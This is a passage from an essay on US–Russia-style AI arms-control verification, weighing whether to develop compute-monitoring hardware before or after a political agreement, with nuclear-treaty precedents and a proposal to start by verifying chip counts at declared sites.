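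The best reason to start early is that the hardware takes longer to build than a political crisis lasts. In 1946 public support for international control of atomic energy began to fade within months. If an accident made both governments willing to sign, but only for a year, and the monitoring equipment took three years to develop, engineers would have to start at least two years before the accident. Otherwise the governments would have to choose between an agreement they could not check and no agreement. An early start would also be cheap by the industry's standards, since the $100 million that Petrie and Aarne allowed for a first version of their guarantee processor is about 1 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter of 2026.

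The other group would seek political agreement first, because it thinks governments find ways to verify a deal once they want one. The early nuclear treaties support this view. Washington and Moscow began by limiting weapons that satellites could count, and accepted inspectors inside each other's bases only after years of dealing with each other. The Carnegie Endowment suggests an even smaller first step, "safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer and the countries share some warnings and methods through official and unofficial talks. This needs no verification, because a country benefits from using good safety advice even if its rival does not use it.

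Starting with politics also helps engineers know what to build. Amodo, which makes verification hardware, says it needs guidance from governments and companies about which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim. A team could spend three years perfecting a way to measure total FLOP and then find that negotiators had settled on a ban on automated research. A government that doesn't want a deal can also always delay one by saying that verification isn't ready, and researchers who keep listing unsolved problems make that excuse more believable.

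Political agreements without a way to verify compliance have a poor record where cheating could bring a decisive advantage. In 1946 Gromyko proposed banning the bomb before anyone had a way to find hidden ones, and the Americans refused for that reason. An AI limit signed on the same terms might collapse as soon as one state heard a rumour that another had a secret data centre.

On balance the case for building now is stronger, mainly because it is cheap and does not commit anyone to a limit. Inspectors could also enter large data centres with the methods they have today, without waiting for perfect tools. The two governments could use their new dialogue to pick one narrow claim, such as the number of chips at a declared site, and have engineers from both countries test ways of checking it. This would not persuade a president who thinks the danger is a hoax, but it would give a later president,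 or the same one after a bad accident, an agreement to sign that the other side could check.
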